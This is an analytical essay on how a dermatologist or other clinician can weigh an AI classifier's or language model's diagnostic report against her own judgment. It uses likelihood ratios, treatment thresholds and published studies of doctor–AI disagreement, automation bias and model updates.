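Before deciding what to do about the mole, the dermatologist has to judge how far the classifier's report should change her mind. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this the reconciliation problem, a name he takes from a 2020 article by the philosopher Maya Krishnan. A doctor faces it when she doesn't understand the reasoning behind an output, and so can't tell how much it should raise or lower her confidence in her own judgement.

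One proposed solution is to follow the doctor or the system, whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that people often don't know which is more reliable, and that the answer can depend on the group of patients they use for the comparison. A classifier might do better than dermatologists across a country but worse at one clinic. He sees no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons over the others.

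This counts against choosing between the dermatologist's judgment and the classifier's, but she doesn't have to choose. A doctor reading a blood test asks how much more often the result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it, not whether the laboratory is more reliable than she is, and adjusts her opinion accordingly. The dermatologist can use the report in the same way without knowing how the classifier produced it.

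### The mole in numbers

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of melanoma are its probability divided by the probability that the mole is something else. The dermatologist gives melanoma a probability of 0.20, so her odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or one to four. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, write Bayes' rule in this form:

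odds after the result = likelihood ratio × odds before the result

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the disease is present divided by its probability if the disease is absent. For a report of melanoma, it is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For a report of "benign", it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and its mistakes are unrelated to the dermatologist's. It reports melanoma for 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Her odds that the mole is melanoma rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or 0.69. If she trusts the report this much, she can no longer think the mole is probably benign.

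A ratio of 9 is generous, since ADAE's results give a ratio of about 2.8 in the German study and about 1.5 at the more sensitive setting in the PROVE-AI study. But the calculation requires only a record of how often the classifier gives each label to each kind of mole, not the classifier's confidence score, which Grote and Berens thought the clinician couldn't compare with her own.

Now suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the report is uninformative for this patient, perhaps because the clinic has just changed its camera. In that case, let the classifier report melanoma half the time whether or not the mole is one. Then:

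probability of the report if the mole is a melanoma = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

probability of the report if it is not = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22

The likelihood ratio falls to about 3.5, and the probability of melanoma after the report is 0.47.

The disagreement itself gives her some reason to trust the classifier less. A working classifier would report melanoma for 26% of the moles to which she gives 0.20, and an uninformative one for 50%. A report of melanoma therefore raises the chance that the classifier is uninformative from 30% to about 45%. She doubts the classifier partly because it contradicts her, but this doesn't breach Christensen's independence principle if her 0.20 is well calibrated, because a stranger who knew only that one in five such moles is a melanoma would lower his trust by the same amount. It would be a mistake to put the 45% back into the formula, because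 that would count her surprise twice and give 0.39.

### Mistakes in common

The calculation so far assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the dermatologist's. That is doubtful, since both rely on the mole's border and colour. Imagine 100 melanomas, of which doctors catch 75. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 might catch all of those 75 but only 15 of the 25 that doctors miss. Its sensitivity on melanomas that doctors call benign is then 15 / 25, or 0.6, and the dermatologist needs this figure because she has just called the mole benign.

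She also needs to know the classifier's specificity on such moles, which may be lower at her clinic than in the published tests. Marchetti and colleagues found that ADAE correctly cleared 60.3 per cent of harmless lesions on undamaged skin but only 33.3 per cent of those surrounded by sun damage. If the classifier's specificity is 0.8 among the moles that doctors at her clinic call benign, and its sensitivity is 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the probability of melanoma after the report is 0.43.

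But shared mistakes don't always weaken a report. Harmless moles that look benign to a doctor may also be easy for the classifier to identify, so it may raise fewer false alarms on them. If its specificity on these moles were 0.95, then even with a sensitivity of 0.6 the likelihood ratio would be 12, and the probability of melanoma would be 0.75, higher than the 0.69 she got by assuming unrelated mistakes. So someone has to measure how the classifier performs on the moles that doctors clear, because it isn't enough for her to know that she and the classifier tend to be wrong together.

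Evidence from another kind of test suggests that the difference can be large. Deacon, Smith and Judson-Torres (2021), in *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis*, review a test that measures the activity of 23 genes in tissue from a lesion. In one comparison, its likelihood ratio was 12.4 on 39 lesions that were easy to classify under the microscope and 2.6 on 78 that were hard. A positive result would raise a probability of 0.20 to 0.76 with the first ratio and to 0.39 with the second. The test isn't an AI system and the samples are small, but the same caution applies to an AI classifier, because a mole on which a competent doctor and a good classifier disagree is probably one of the harder ones.

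### When a biopsy is worth doing

The dermatologist also has to decide whether the probability is high enough to justify a biopsy. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a rule for such decisions in 1975. According to *The threshold model revisited*, they asked at what probability of disease the doctor or patient making the decision is indifferent between treating and not treating. That probability is called the action threshold.

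Suppose a biopsy helps a patient with melanoma three times as much as it harms a patient without melanoma. If the probability of melanoma is p, the expected benefit is 3p and the expected harm is 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 0.25. In general, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r), where r is the benefit to the sick divided by the harm to the healthy.

Nixon and colleagues point out that doctors often can't put a number on r in advance, and suggest working backwards from the probability. If the probability is p, acting is worthwhile only if r is at least (1 − p) / p. At a probability of 0.20, failing to treat a sick patient must be at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one. The dermatologist could ask her patient whether it is that much worse, which may be easier to answer than a question about thresholds.

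| What the dermatologist assumes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of melanoma | A biopsy is worthwhile if r is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report yet | none | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| The report is as informative as in testing | 9 | 0.69 | 0.4 |
| There is a 30% chance that it is uninformative | 3.5 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| The classifier does worse on moles that doctors call benign | 3 | 0.43 | 1.3 |

Before the report, the probability that the mole was malignant was just below the threshold of 0.25, so she had no need to biopsy it. After the report, the probability is above the threshold on every assumption in the table. If it is 0.47 or 0.43, she may reject the diagnosis, because the mole is still more likely benign than not. But she must not dismiss the report, because it has raised the probability enough to justify a biopsy.

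For her plan to stay unchanged, she would have to doubt the classifier enough to bring the likelihood ratio down to 4/3. That means being about 82% sure, before seeing the report, that it would be uninformative. A vague worry about black boxes is hardly that strong a doubt.

The figure of 82 per cent depends on how close she was to the threshold, and in practice the threshold is usually lower. Marchetti and colleagues give a range of 2 to 20 per cent for biopsies to rule out melanoma. At a threshold of 5 per cent, missing one melanoma is as bad as doing 19 unnecessary biopsies. Deacon and colleagues estimate that some dermatologists biopsy about two lesions for every melanoma they find, and primary care doctors about 30. These are averages, so the least suspicious lesions each doctor biopsies must be even less likely to be melanomas.

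With thresholds this low, a dermatologist who gave a mole a 0.20 chance of being melanoma would biopsy it without consulting a classifier. The disagreement matters more for a mole to which she gives only a 0.02 chance. If her threshold is 0.05 and she trusts the classifier fully, a report of melanoma raises the probability to 0.16, and she should biopsy the mole even though she is still 84% confident that it is benign. But she could keep her plan not to biopsy if she were about 45% sure that the report would be uninformative. When a doctor starts well below her threshold, moderate doubt about the system can be enough to justify leaving her plan unchanged.

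The exact amount of doubt matters more for treatments that can do serious harm. If a drug helps the sick about as much as it harms the healthy, the threshold for treatment is close to one half. A probability of 0.69 then favours giving the drug and 0.43 favours withholding it, so the doctor has to decide how informative the report is.

### Overriding an all-clear

In the reverse of the mole case, the dermatologist gives melanoma a probability of 0.80 and the classifier reports "benign". With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1/9, so her odds of melanoma fall from 4 to 0.44, a probability of 0.31. If she trusts the classifier fully, she should now think the mole is probably benign. But 0.31 is above the biopsy threshold of 0.25, so she should still override the all-clear and biopsy the mole, even if she has no doubts about the system.

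*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) generalises this with two thresholds. Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above a "test-treatment" threshold she should treat without testing. If running the classifier costs nothing, these thresholds are about 0.04 and 0.75 in the mole example, and the classifier can change what she does only if her own probability of melanoma lies between them. Below 0.04, she shouldn't do a biopsy even if the classifier reports melanoma, and above 0.75 she should do one even if it gives an all-clear.

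Marchetti and colleagues asked dermatologists what they would do after seeing ADAE's scores, although every lesion was biopsied anyway. The dermatologists would still have biopsied 42 of the 193 lesions that ADAE scored as low-risk, and 2 of those 42 were melanomas. Only 1 of the other 151 was a melanoma. The dermatologists did less well when they overrode a warning. The counts imply that they would have declined to biopsy 24 of the 410 lesions that ADAE flagged, and that 3 of those 24 were melanomas, or one in eight, well above a 5 per cent threshold. These numbers are very small, and the dermatologists would have monitored some of these lesions or tested them in other ways. Still, the results fit the arithmetic, by which a doctor needs much stronger grounds to leave a flagged mole alone than to biopsy a cleared one.

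### Doubting the 0.20

The calculation used the dermatologist's own estimate of a 0.20 probability of melanoma, which may be wrong. Suppose a review of her past cases shows that when she is 80% confident that a mole is benign, she is right only 65% of the time. Her estimate should then have been 0.35, which is above the threshold of 0.25, so she should have planned a biopsy before the classifier produced any report.

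A much smaller error would have put her above the threshold. Her 80% only needed to be a little too high, with the correct figure just under 75%. In this example, that overconfidence of just over five points matters as much as the 82% doubt about the classifier that she would need to leave her plan unchanged. A doctor who concentrates on how the classifier reached its answer may overlook an error in her own estimate.

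Doubt about the classifier moves its likelihood ratio towards 1, so the doctor's final probability stays closer to her starting probability of 0.20. If she distrusts her own reading of the mole, she should change the starting probability itself, moving it towards the proportion of melanomas among similar moles, which may be higher or lower than 0.20.

She might well have overestimated the risk. Nixon and colleagues reanalyse a study in which 553 medical practitioners considered four clinical scenarios and widely overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after test results. If her estimate of 0.20 should have been 0.10, the report would raise the probability to 0.50 if she trusted it fully. She should still do the biopsy, but she would have no reason to prefer either diagnosis.

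Lackey's argument relies on the doctor's knowledge of her own state, which belongs in this part of the calculation. If the dermatologist is at the end of a long shift, she can ask how often doctors in that condition are right when they are 80% confident. If nobody has kept that record, she has to guess, just as she has to guess how often the classifier fails on a new camera. She should also settle on her own probability before she sees the report. Otherwise the report may influence it, and she would count the same evidence twice.

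### What opacity hides

Suppose a neural network and a list of rules that a doctor can read have the same sensitivity and specificity on the same kinds of patients. If the dermatologist sees only their labels, a report of melanoma from either one has the same likelihood ratio. Being unable to read the network gives her no reason to expect a higher error rate than it had in testing.

The classifiers differ in how much she can learn about the way they reached their answers. With the readable one, she might notice that a pen mark had triggered the rule for an irregular border, and treat the report as uninformative. Or she might find that the report depended on a feature that rarely occurs in harmless moles, and trust it more than usual. With the network she can't tell these cases apart, so she has to give both reports the average weight. Opacity therefore hides the signs that a particular case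 is an exception, but doesn't by itself lower the system's expected reliability.

So opacity alone can't justify the 30% in the example, because the measured error rates already include ordinary failures. The dermatologist needs some reason to think that this patient, photograph or clinic differs from those in the tests.

But opacity can make that sort of doubt harder to settle. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it may undermine efforts to ensure that a model's performance generalises and to get the best joint decisions from clinicians and machines. If nobody knows which features a network uses, it is harder to predict in which new clinics it will perform poorly. A dermatologist who is the first to use it on a new group of patients therefore has more reason to worry than if she could read its rules. She has less reason to worry as evidence from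 that group comes in.

### Other signs of an exception

Doctors can look for signs of trouble outside the system. Grote's 2021 commentary on Durán and Jongsma, *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know*, argues that developers and physicians still have higher-order evidence about whether to trust an opaque system. For the dermatologist, the most useful evidence probably comes from tests on similar patients, the quality of the photograph, the system's warnings and its record at her own clinic.

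Tests on similar patients can show that a report is uninformative even if no one knows how the system produced it. Marchetti and colleagues' study included 11 lesions with no pigment, and ADAE flagged all of them, although 8 were benign. If that pattern held in a larger sample, a flag on an unpigmented lesion would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The dermatologist could then discount the report just by noticing that the lesion had no pigment.

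She can check the photograph herself for blur, hair or a pen mark. Hatherley notes that changes in an image's orientation or lighting can produce badly wrong classifications. She could take another picture of the same mole, and if the label changes, she has a reason to doubt both labels. If it doesn't change, she has learned less, since a classifier can make the same mistake on both pictures.

A warning from the system could be even more valuable. MIT News reported in March 2026 on work towards a medical AI that checks whether its confidence exceeds what the evidence supports. If so, the system is supposed to flag the mismatch and request specific tests or recommend a specialist.

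Suppose again that the classifier's report has a 30% chance of being uninformative, and that such a warning appears in 90% of the uninformative cases and 5% of the others. If the classifier reports melanoma with a warning, the probability of melanoma is 0.23, just below the threshold of 0.25. If it reports melanoma without a warning, the probability is 0.65. Without the warning system, the dermatologist would have had to use 0.47 in both cases. She still can't reconstruct the diagnosis, but she now has much of the information that opacity hid from her. How much the warnings help depends on how well they work, so researchers would have to test them as carefully as the diagnoses.

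The record at her own clinic matters because doctors differ in which moles they select. In Marchetti and colleagues' study, one dermatologist biopsied about 17 lesions for each melanoma, and ADAE cleared 45 per cent of that doctor's harmless lesions. Another biopsied about two for each melanoma, and ADAE flagged all 56 of that doctor's lesions, 29 of which were melanomas. A flag therefore gave the second doctor no information, though the underlying numerical scores ranked the lesions better than chance. That doctor would have overestimated how informative a flag was by relying on the study's overall sensitivity and specificity.

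### When an update changes the diagnosis

A local record can go out of date. Hatherley explains that a system's performance may decline when the patients, the recording software or people's reasons for seeing a doctor change, so developers retrain it on new data. But retraining can also change its answers for the same inputs. He imagines a doctor who gets different diagnoses for two patients who are alike in every relevant way because she used the system before an update for one and after it for the other. Two hospitals can also get different diagnoses for such patients if each updates its own copy of the system separately.

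He calls the resulting difficulty update opacity. It occurs when experts can't explain why the current version of a system gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Suppose the dermatologist's classifier labelled a photograph of the mole benign in March and, after an update, labels the same photograph melanoma in April. She now has to reconcile her diagnosis with two contradictory reports.

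Hatherley warns that an update can improve a system overall without improving every answer, so the dermatologist can't assume that the newer version is right. Suppose the old version was right about 900 of 1,000 moles and the new one is right about 920. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the score is 0.95, the new version is right about 855 of those 900 moles and wrong about the other 45. To reach 920, it must also be right about 65 moles that the old version got wrong. With only two possible labels, the versions give different labels for 110 moles, and the new one is right about 65 of them, or 59%. Because the dermatologist knows that the March version gave a different label, the April report is much weaker evidence than the new version's 92% accuracy suggests.

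Doctors also learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make those lessons wrong. Hatherley cites research in which the joint performance of people and AI systems dropped sharply after updates and recovered only as users adjusted. A dermatologist who has learned that her classifier is usually wrong about moles on the scalp may keep overruling it there after an update has fixed the problem.

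With each update, developers could publish a notice of changes in the system's error rates and training data. Hatherley thinks such notices would be too general to explain a particular change of diagnosis, and that frequent updates would make them impractical. He also thinks retesting the system doesn't solve the problem, because what matters is how well the doctor and the system do together. But a hospital could make retesting more useful by running both versions on stored photographs with known diagnoses, then telling its doctors where the answers changed and which version was right. This would give the dermatologist a reason to trust one report more than the other, though it wouldn't explain the changes.

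### Where the calculation is open to dispute

Nobody has measured the 30% in the example, and a dermatologist would usually have to guess it. Even the sensitivity and specificity are less certain than they look, because they depend on pathologists' diagnoses. Deacon and colleagues cite a study of 187 pathologists in which individual diagnoses of the thinnest invasive melanomas matched the consensus only 43% of the time.

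How the classifier fails also matters. In the example, an uninformative classifier reports melanoma half the time. If it instead reports melanoma every time, a 30% chance of failure leaves the probability of melanoma at 0.39 rather than 0.47, and the dermatologist would need to be only about 70% sure of the failure, rather than 82%, to keep her original plan.

A doctor who distrusts such numbers can still check whether her plan would change within the range she finds plausible. If the chance that the report is uninformative lies anywhere between 10% and 60%, the probability of melanoma lies between 0.61 and 0.33. A biopsy is worthwhile across that whole range, so she doesn't need a precise figure for this mole. She would need one for a treatment with a threshold near one half, and the calculation can't supply it.

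Some would say she should be more cautious when she doesn't know the odds. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made this idea famous in 1961 with bets on coloured balls. Many people would rather bet on an urn they know contains 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they bet on. Similarly, a doctor might prefer her own judgement, whose weaknesses she thinks she knows, to a machine's, which might fail in ways she doesn't know.

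*Rational decision making in medicine* explains that the threshold rests on expected utility theory, under which people should choose the option with the best probability-weighted average outcome. The paper describes this theory as the only known one that satisfies all the mathematical axioms of rational choice. The usual preference in Ellsberg's example breaks one of those axioms, so anyone who thinks the preference is reasonable will reject the axiom.

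Even so, caution doesn't justify the dermatologist's leaving the mole alone. If she discounts the report because she can't say how likely the classifier is to be wrong, she risks missing a cancer. Someone who wanted to avoid the worst outcome would do the biopsy. Caution is less useful as a guide for Dr Parker, whose patient could die from either a clot or a bleed.

The remaining dispute is over how to avoid counting the same evidence twice. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes rules for revising one's confidence after learning someone else's. One rule, upco, multiplies the two people's odds. If the dermatologist gives melanoma a probability of 0.20 and a well-calibrated classifier gives it 0.80, the combined odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 0.50. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), upco effectively adds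 the other party's evidence to one's own when the opinions are about objective chances. That would suit a doctor who can't see the evidence behind an output.

But Upco goes wrong when the two opinions rely on some of the same information. Suppose one in five moles of a certain kind is a melanoma, and neither the dermatologist nor the classifier finds anything unusual about this one. Each gives melanoma a probability of 0.20, which is correct. Upco multiplies their odds, 0.25 by 0.25, and gives a probability of about 0.06, because it counts the rarity of melanoma twice. Likelihood ratios avoid this error because they are calculated from sensitivity, a rate among melanomas, and specificity, a rate among other lesions, and neither rate includes how common melanoma is.

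They don't remove the overlap when the doctor and the classifier both rely on the same regular border. The remedy is to use the classifier's sensitivity and specificity among moles that doctors call benign, but that group includes both moles they cleared at a glance and moles they hesitated over, and the classifier may do much better on one kind than the other. A language model adds further overlap if the dermatologist types her own impression into the case history. If she writes that the mole looks harmless and the model answers "benign", its answer may partly reflect her own opinion.

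## Who is right when doctors and systems disagree

The comparison of Systems A and B showed that a dermatologist can't infer from a classifier's overall accuracy how often it is right when it contradicts her. That rate may also depend on whether the system reports a disease she has ruled out or clears a patient she thinks is ill.

Suppose a doctor and a classifier each judge the same 1,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas. The counts are invented.

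| | Melanomas | Harmless moles | Doctor right | System right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report melanoma | 65 | 20 | 65 | 65 |
| Only the system reports melanoma | 25 | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| Only the doctor reports melanoma | 5 | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| Both report "benign" | 5 | 760 | 760 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 890 | 910 |

The classifier is more accurate overall, and it is right in 85 of the 150 disputes. But when only the classifier reports melanoma, which happens in 85 disputes, the doctor is right in 60. She is right in only 5 of the other 65, where only she reports melanoma. Melanoma is rare enough in this group that "benign" is usually the right answer in a dispute, whichever side gives it.

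Even so, 25 of the 85 moles that only the classifier flags (29 per cent) are melanomas. This is above the range of biopsy thresholds that Marchetti and colleagues give, so she should still do the biopsy.

### Disputed mammograms

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for both kinds of dispute. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women screened for breast cancer at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and for 260,739 women at least one of them used a viewer with AI support.

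The AI tagged the least suspicious scans "normal". For the most suspicious ones, it provided a "safety net". If the radiologist, reading without help, called one of these scans normal, the viewer showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to accept or reject the AI's suggestion.

The AI's score was high enough to trigger the safety net for 3,959 scans. Radiologists had read 2,233 of these as normal, so they saw an alert. They changed their reading 1,077 times and kept it 1,156 times. The changed readings led to 541 recalls for further tests, which found 204 cancers.

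At least one in eleven of the disputed scans came from a woman with cancer. The radiologists' first reading was probably right in most of these disputes. Even if the rejected alerts pointed to cancer as often as the accepted ones, about 19 per cent of the time, four out of five of the women would have had no cancer. But screening found cancer in only about 6 in 1,000 women in the AI group, so the risk after an alert was at least fourteen times as high. Recalls that followed an accepted alert found cancer 38 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent for all recalls in that group.

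In the opposite kind of dispute, the AI tagged a scan normal but the radiologists sent it to a consensus conference, where the readers discuss a suspicious scan with a senior colleague. The AI group had 8,032 of these disputes, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 400 disputes. As far as anyone knows, then, the AI's tag was nearly always right, but 20 women had their cancers found because radiologists overrode it. The radiologists might have questioned more tags if they hadn't been able to see them before reading the scans.

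PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some preferred it for scans already tagged normal. After adjusting for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with a similar number of recalls. Of the 204 cancers found after an alert, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous, so the women may have gained nothing from the AI's correct diagnosis.

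### Overriding reports of blood clots

Emergency doctors often order a CT scan when they suspect a pulmonary embolism, the kind of clot Dr Parker's patient had. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 such scans in an American hospital system that introduced an AI detector in stages from 2019. Three-quarters of the scans after its introduction came from emergency departments. The radiologist and the AI disagreed on 3.3 per cent of scans. In about half of these disagreements only the AI reported a clot, and in the rest only the radiologist did.

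The share of AI-reported clots that the radiologists rejected fell from about 30 per cent in the first year to about 12 per cent by the second. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that fear of liability for a missed clot could have had the same effect. Their data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because nobody independently established which of the disputed scans showed a clot.

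Some patients had another scan within 30 days. A clear second scan doesn't show that the first report was wrong, because clots can dissolve within a month, especially with treatment. Even when both the AI and the radiologist had reported a clot on the first scan, both reported one on only 36 per cent of the later scans. Where only the AI had reported a clot, both reported one on 31 per cent of the later scans, and neither did on 65 per cent. Where only the radiologist had reported a clot, the figures were 15 and 54 per cent. The exact percentages suggest that those two groups were tiny, perhaps 26 and 48 patients.

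Some of the radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported, and others accepted nearly all of them. Part of this variation must be chance, since the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read a median of only seven each. But if the rest reflects real differences in how they judged similar cases, some were overriding the AI too often or too rarely.

Radiologists also seem to have overridden the AI in different ways. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI's reports of clots 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for both the radiologists who did so least often and those who did so most often. The suggested explanation is that those who did so least often bypassed the alerts, while those who did so most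 often examined them closely and found reasons to disagree. If so, radiologists with similar override rates can differ in whether they considered the AI's reports before rejecting them.

Patients whose first scan was disputed were about twice as likely to have another within 30 days (7.2 per cent, against 3.7 per cent of the others). They may have been harder to diagnose. But the extra scans also fit the advice in *Computer Says*, a 2026 editorial by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, to treat disagreement between doctor and AI as a sign of uncertainty instead of assuming that one side has made an error.

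### Language models on written cases

The largest reported lead for a language-model system comes from Microsoft. In June 2025, the company reported that MAI-DxO, in which a language model simulates a panel of doctors with different roles, had correctly diagnosed up to 85.5 per cent of 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty-one British and American doctors averaged about 20 per cent on cases from the same collection. If both scores held for the same set of cases, MAI-DxO would have been right in at least 85 per cent of the disagreements in which one side was right.

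But Microsoft didn't let the doctors use textbooks, search engines or colleagues. The journal also publishes these cases because they are unusual and difficult, and none involved a healthy patient, so the result doesn't show how often MAI-DxO would report a rare disease in someone with a cold. That rate matters to a doctor deciding whether to believe such a report.

A doctor might also feel outnumbered when a simulated panel contradicts her. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied six designs in which several copies of a language model discuss a case. They searched 14,400 runs for failures, using an automated checker they had tested against medical experts. In 98 per cent of cases, copies of the model repeated their initial views instead of returning to the evidence. In 5 per cent, the final answer overrode a correct minority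 view. The views of such a panel, like the outputs of ADAE's 90 networks, shouldn't count as independent opinions.

Most studies of language models report only total scores, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to count the cases where physicians and the model disagreed. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries used CORA, a language model that searches medical sources and cites them. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer to each and could then change their own.

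In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these disputes, or 78 per cent, and the physician in 48. This rate is much more relevant to the dermatologist than CORA's overall accuracy. But the questions covered treatment as well as diagnosis, and the physicians and CORA had the same written facts. With real patients, a doctor may know facts that CORA doesn't, so 78 per cent may overstate how often CORA would be right in such disputes.

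### How far doctors disagree with one another

Doctors also often disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements from HealthBench, a test of medical language models. In that test, 186 physicians judged whether a model's answers met particular criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases.

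Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their judgements, and differences between the criteria accounted for 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent came from the particular case, the way a particular physician responded to it, or chance. If diagnosis is similar, knowing which of its doctors are cautious would help a clinic little in predicting disputes.

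Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree. Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. This is some reason to look for missing facts before arguing about how to weigh the known ones, though missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. The physicians were also grading answers, not diagnosing patients.

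Borgohain and Mariathas mention an older study, closer to diagnosis, in which pathologists agreed on 75.3 per cent of breast biopsies overall but on only 48 per cent of those with borderline abnormal cells. A verdict based on one pathologist's report may therefore be wrong, as with thin melanomas.

### How far to trust each side's confidence

Many disputes would be easy to settle if the doctor's and the system's confidence were both reliable guides to their accuracy. Doctors' confidence is not an especially good guide. In a 2013 study by Ashley Meyer and colleagues, 118 physicians correctly diagnosed about 55 per cent of the easier written cases and 6 per cent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

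*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a later experiment in which Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard asked 227 radiologists to interpret chest X-rays and compared their stated probabilities with an AI system's. The AI did better than 78 per cent of the radiologists at ranking X-rays from least to most likely to show disease, and better than 90 per cent on a measure of how far the stated probabilities were from the truth. The larger lead on the second measure suggests that some radiologists ranked the X-rays well but gave inaccurate probabilities.

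The AI helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. When the AI was uncertain, its output made radiologists less accurate. Rajpurkar therefore proposed showing the AI's output only to doctors who are unsure. That would avoid some harm, but it would also withhold correct warnings from doctors who are confident but mistaken, and the Meyer study suggests there are many such doctors.

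A system may also need recalibrating when a hospital starts using it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system caught 54.1 per cent of cancers with a specificity of 94.3 per cent, while the first human reader caught 43.7 per cent with a specificity of 95.2 per cent. When the researchers ran the system on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold. Before that, a given score may not have meant the same thing as in the original tests.

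A language model's answer can sound confident without giving a probability. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes doctors rely too much on these models, but the studies it covers didn't test this directly.

### Following wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Doctors who see a system's output can follow it when it is wrong, which is the danger in automation bias, or reject it when it is right. Warning doctors against the first mistake can easily encourage the second, so a useful study has to measure both.

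*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the experiment behind the best-known figures on automation bias, which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists scored 50 mammograms for how suspicious they looked, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

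The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted wrong answers better. They kept their own answer 31 of the 48 times (65 per cent) that they were right and CORA was wrong. They adopted CORA's answer 110 of the 171 times (64 per cent) that they were wrong and it was right. They were much more likely to adopt an answer, right or wrong, if they thought its citations supported it.

Although the two rates are nearly equal, the physicians failed to adopt a correct answer from CORA 61 times and gave up a correct answer of their own only 17 times, because CORA was right in most of the disputes. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. By these counts, they would have scored 87.5 per cent if they had adopted every answer CORA gave, and 94 per cent if they had always known which side to believe. So they knew enough to correct some of CORA's errors, but weren't good enough at telling when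 to rely on their own knowledge.

When a system is less reliable, following it too readily does more harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, the experts moved to the AI's side of a 25 per cent cutoff 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

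In a randomised trial of a system for reading lung tissue, by contrast, the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists went wrong by adopting the AI's mistake in 12 of those 120, which is a tenth of its mistakes but very few patients. Accuracy also fell in another 20 observations that didn't meet the trial's definition of adopting an AI error. Some of those may reflect the ordinary variation between two readings of the same slide, which researchers could easily mistake for the influence of AI.

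Rajpurkar's radiologists made the opposite mistake by giving the AI's output too little weight, which his team calls automation neglect. As a result, the AI's help didn't improve their average accuracy, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. Whether doctors in general trust AI too much or too little seems to depend on the task, the system and the doctor.

### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

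*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a trial published in 2024, in which Ethan Goh and colleagues gave some physicians access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and let others use only conventional resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

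Later studies have found clearer benefits for doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 they had set up to compare its assessment with the physician's. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes REFINe, a trial in which doctors used GPT-5's suggestions on difficult kidney cases.

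| Study and measure | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues: score for diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |
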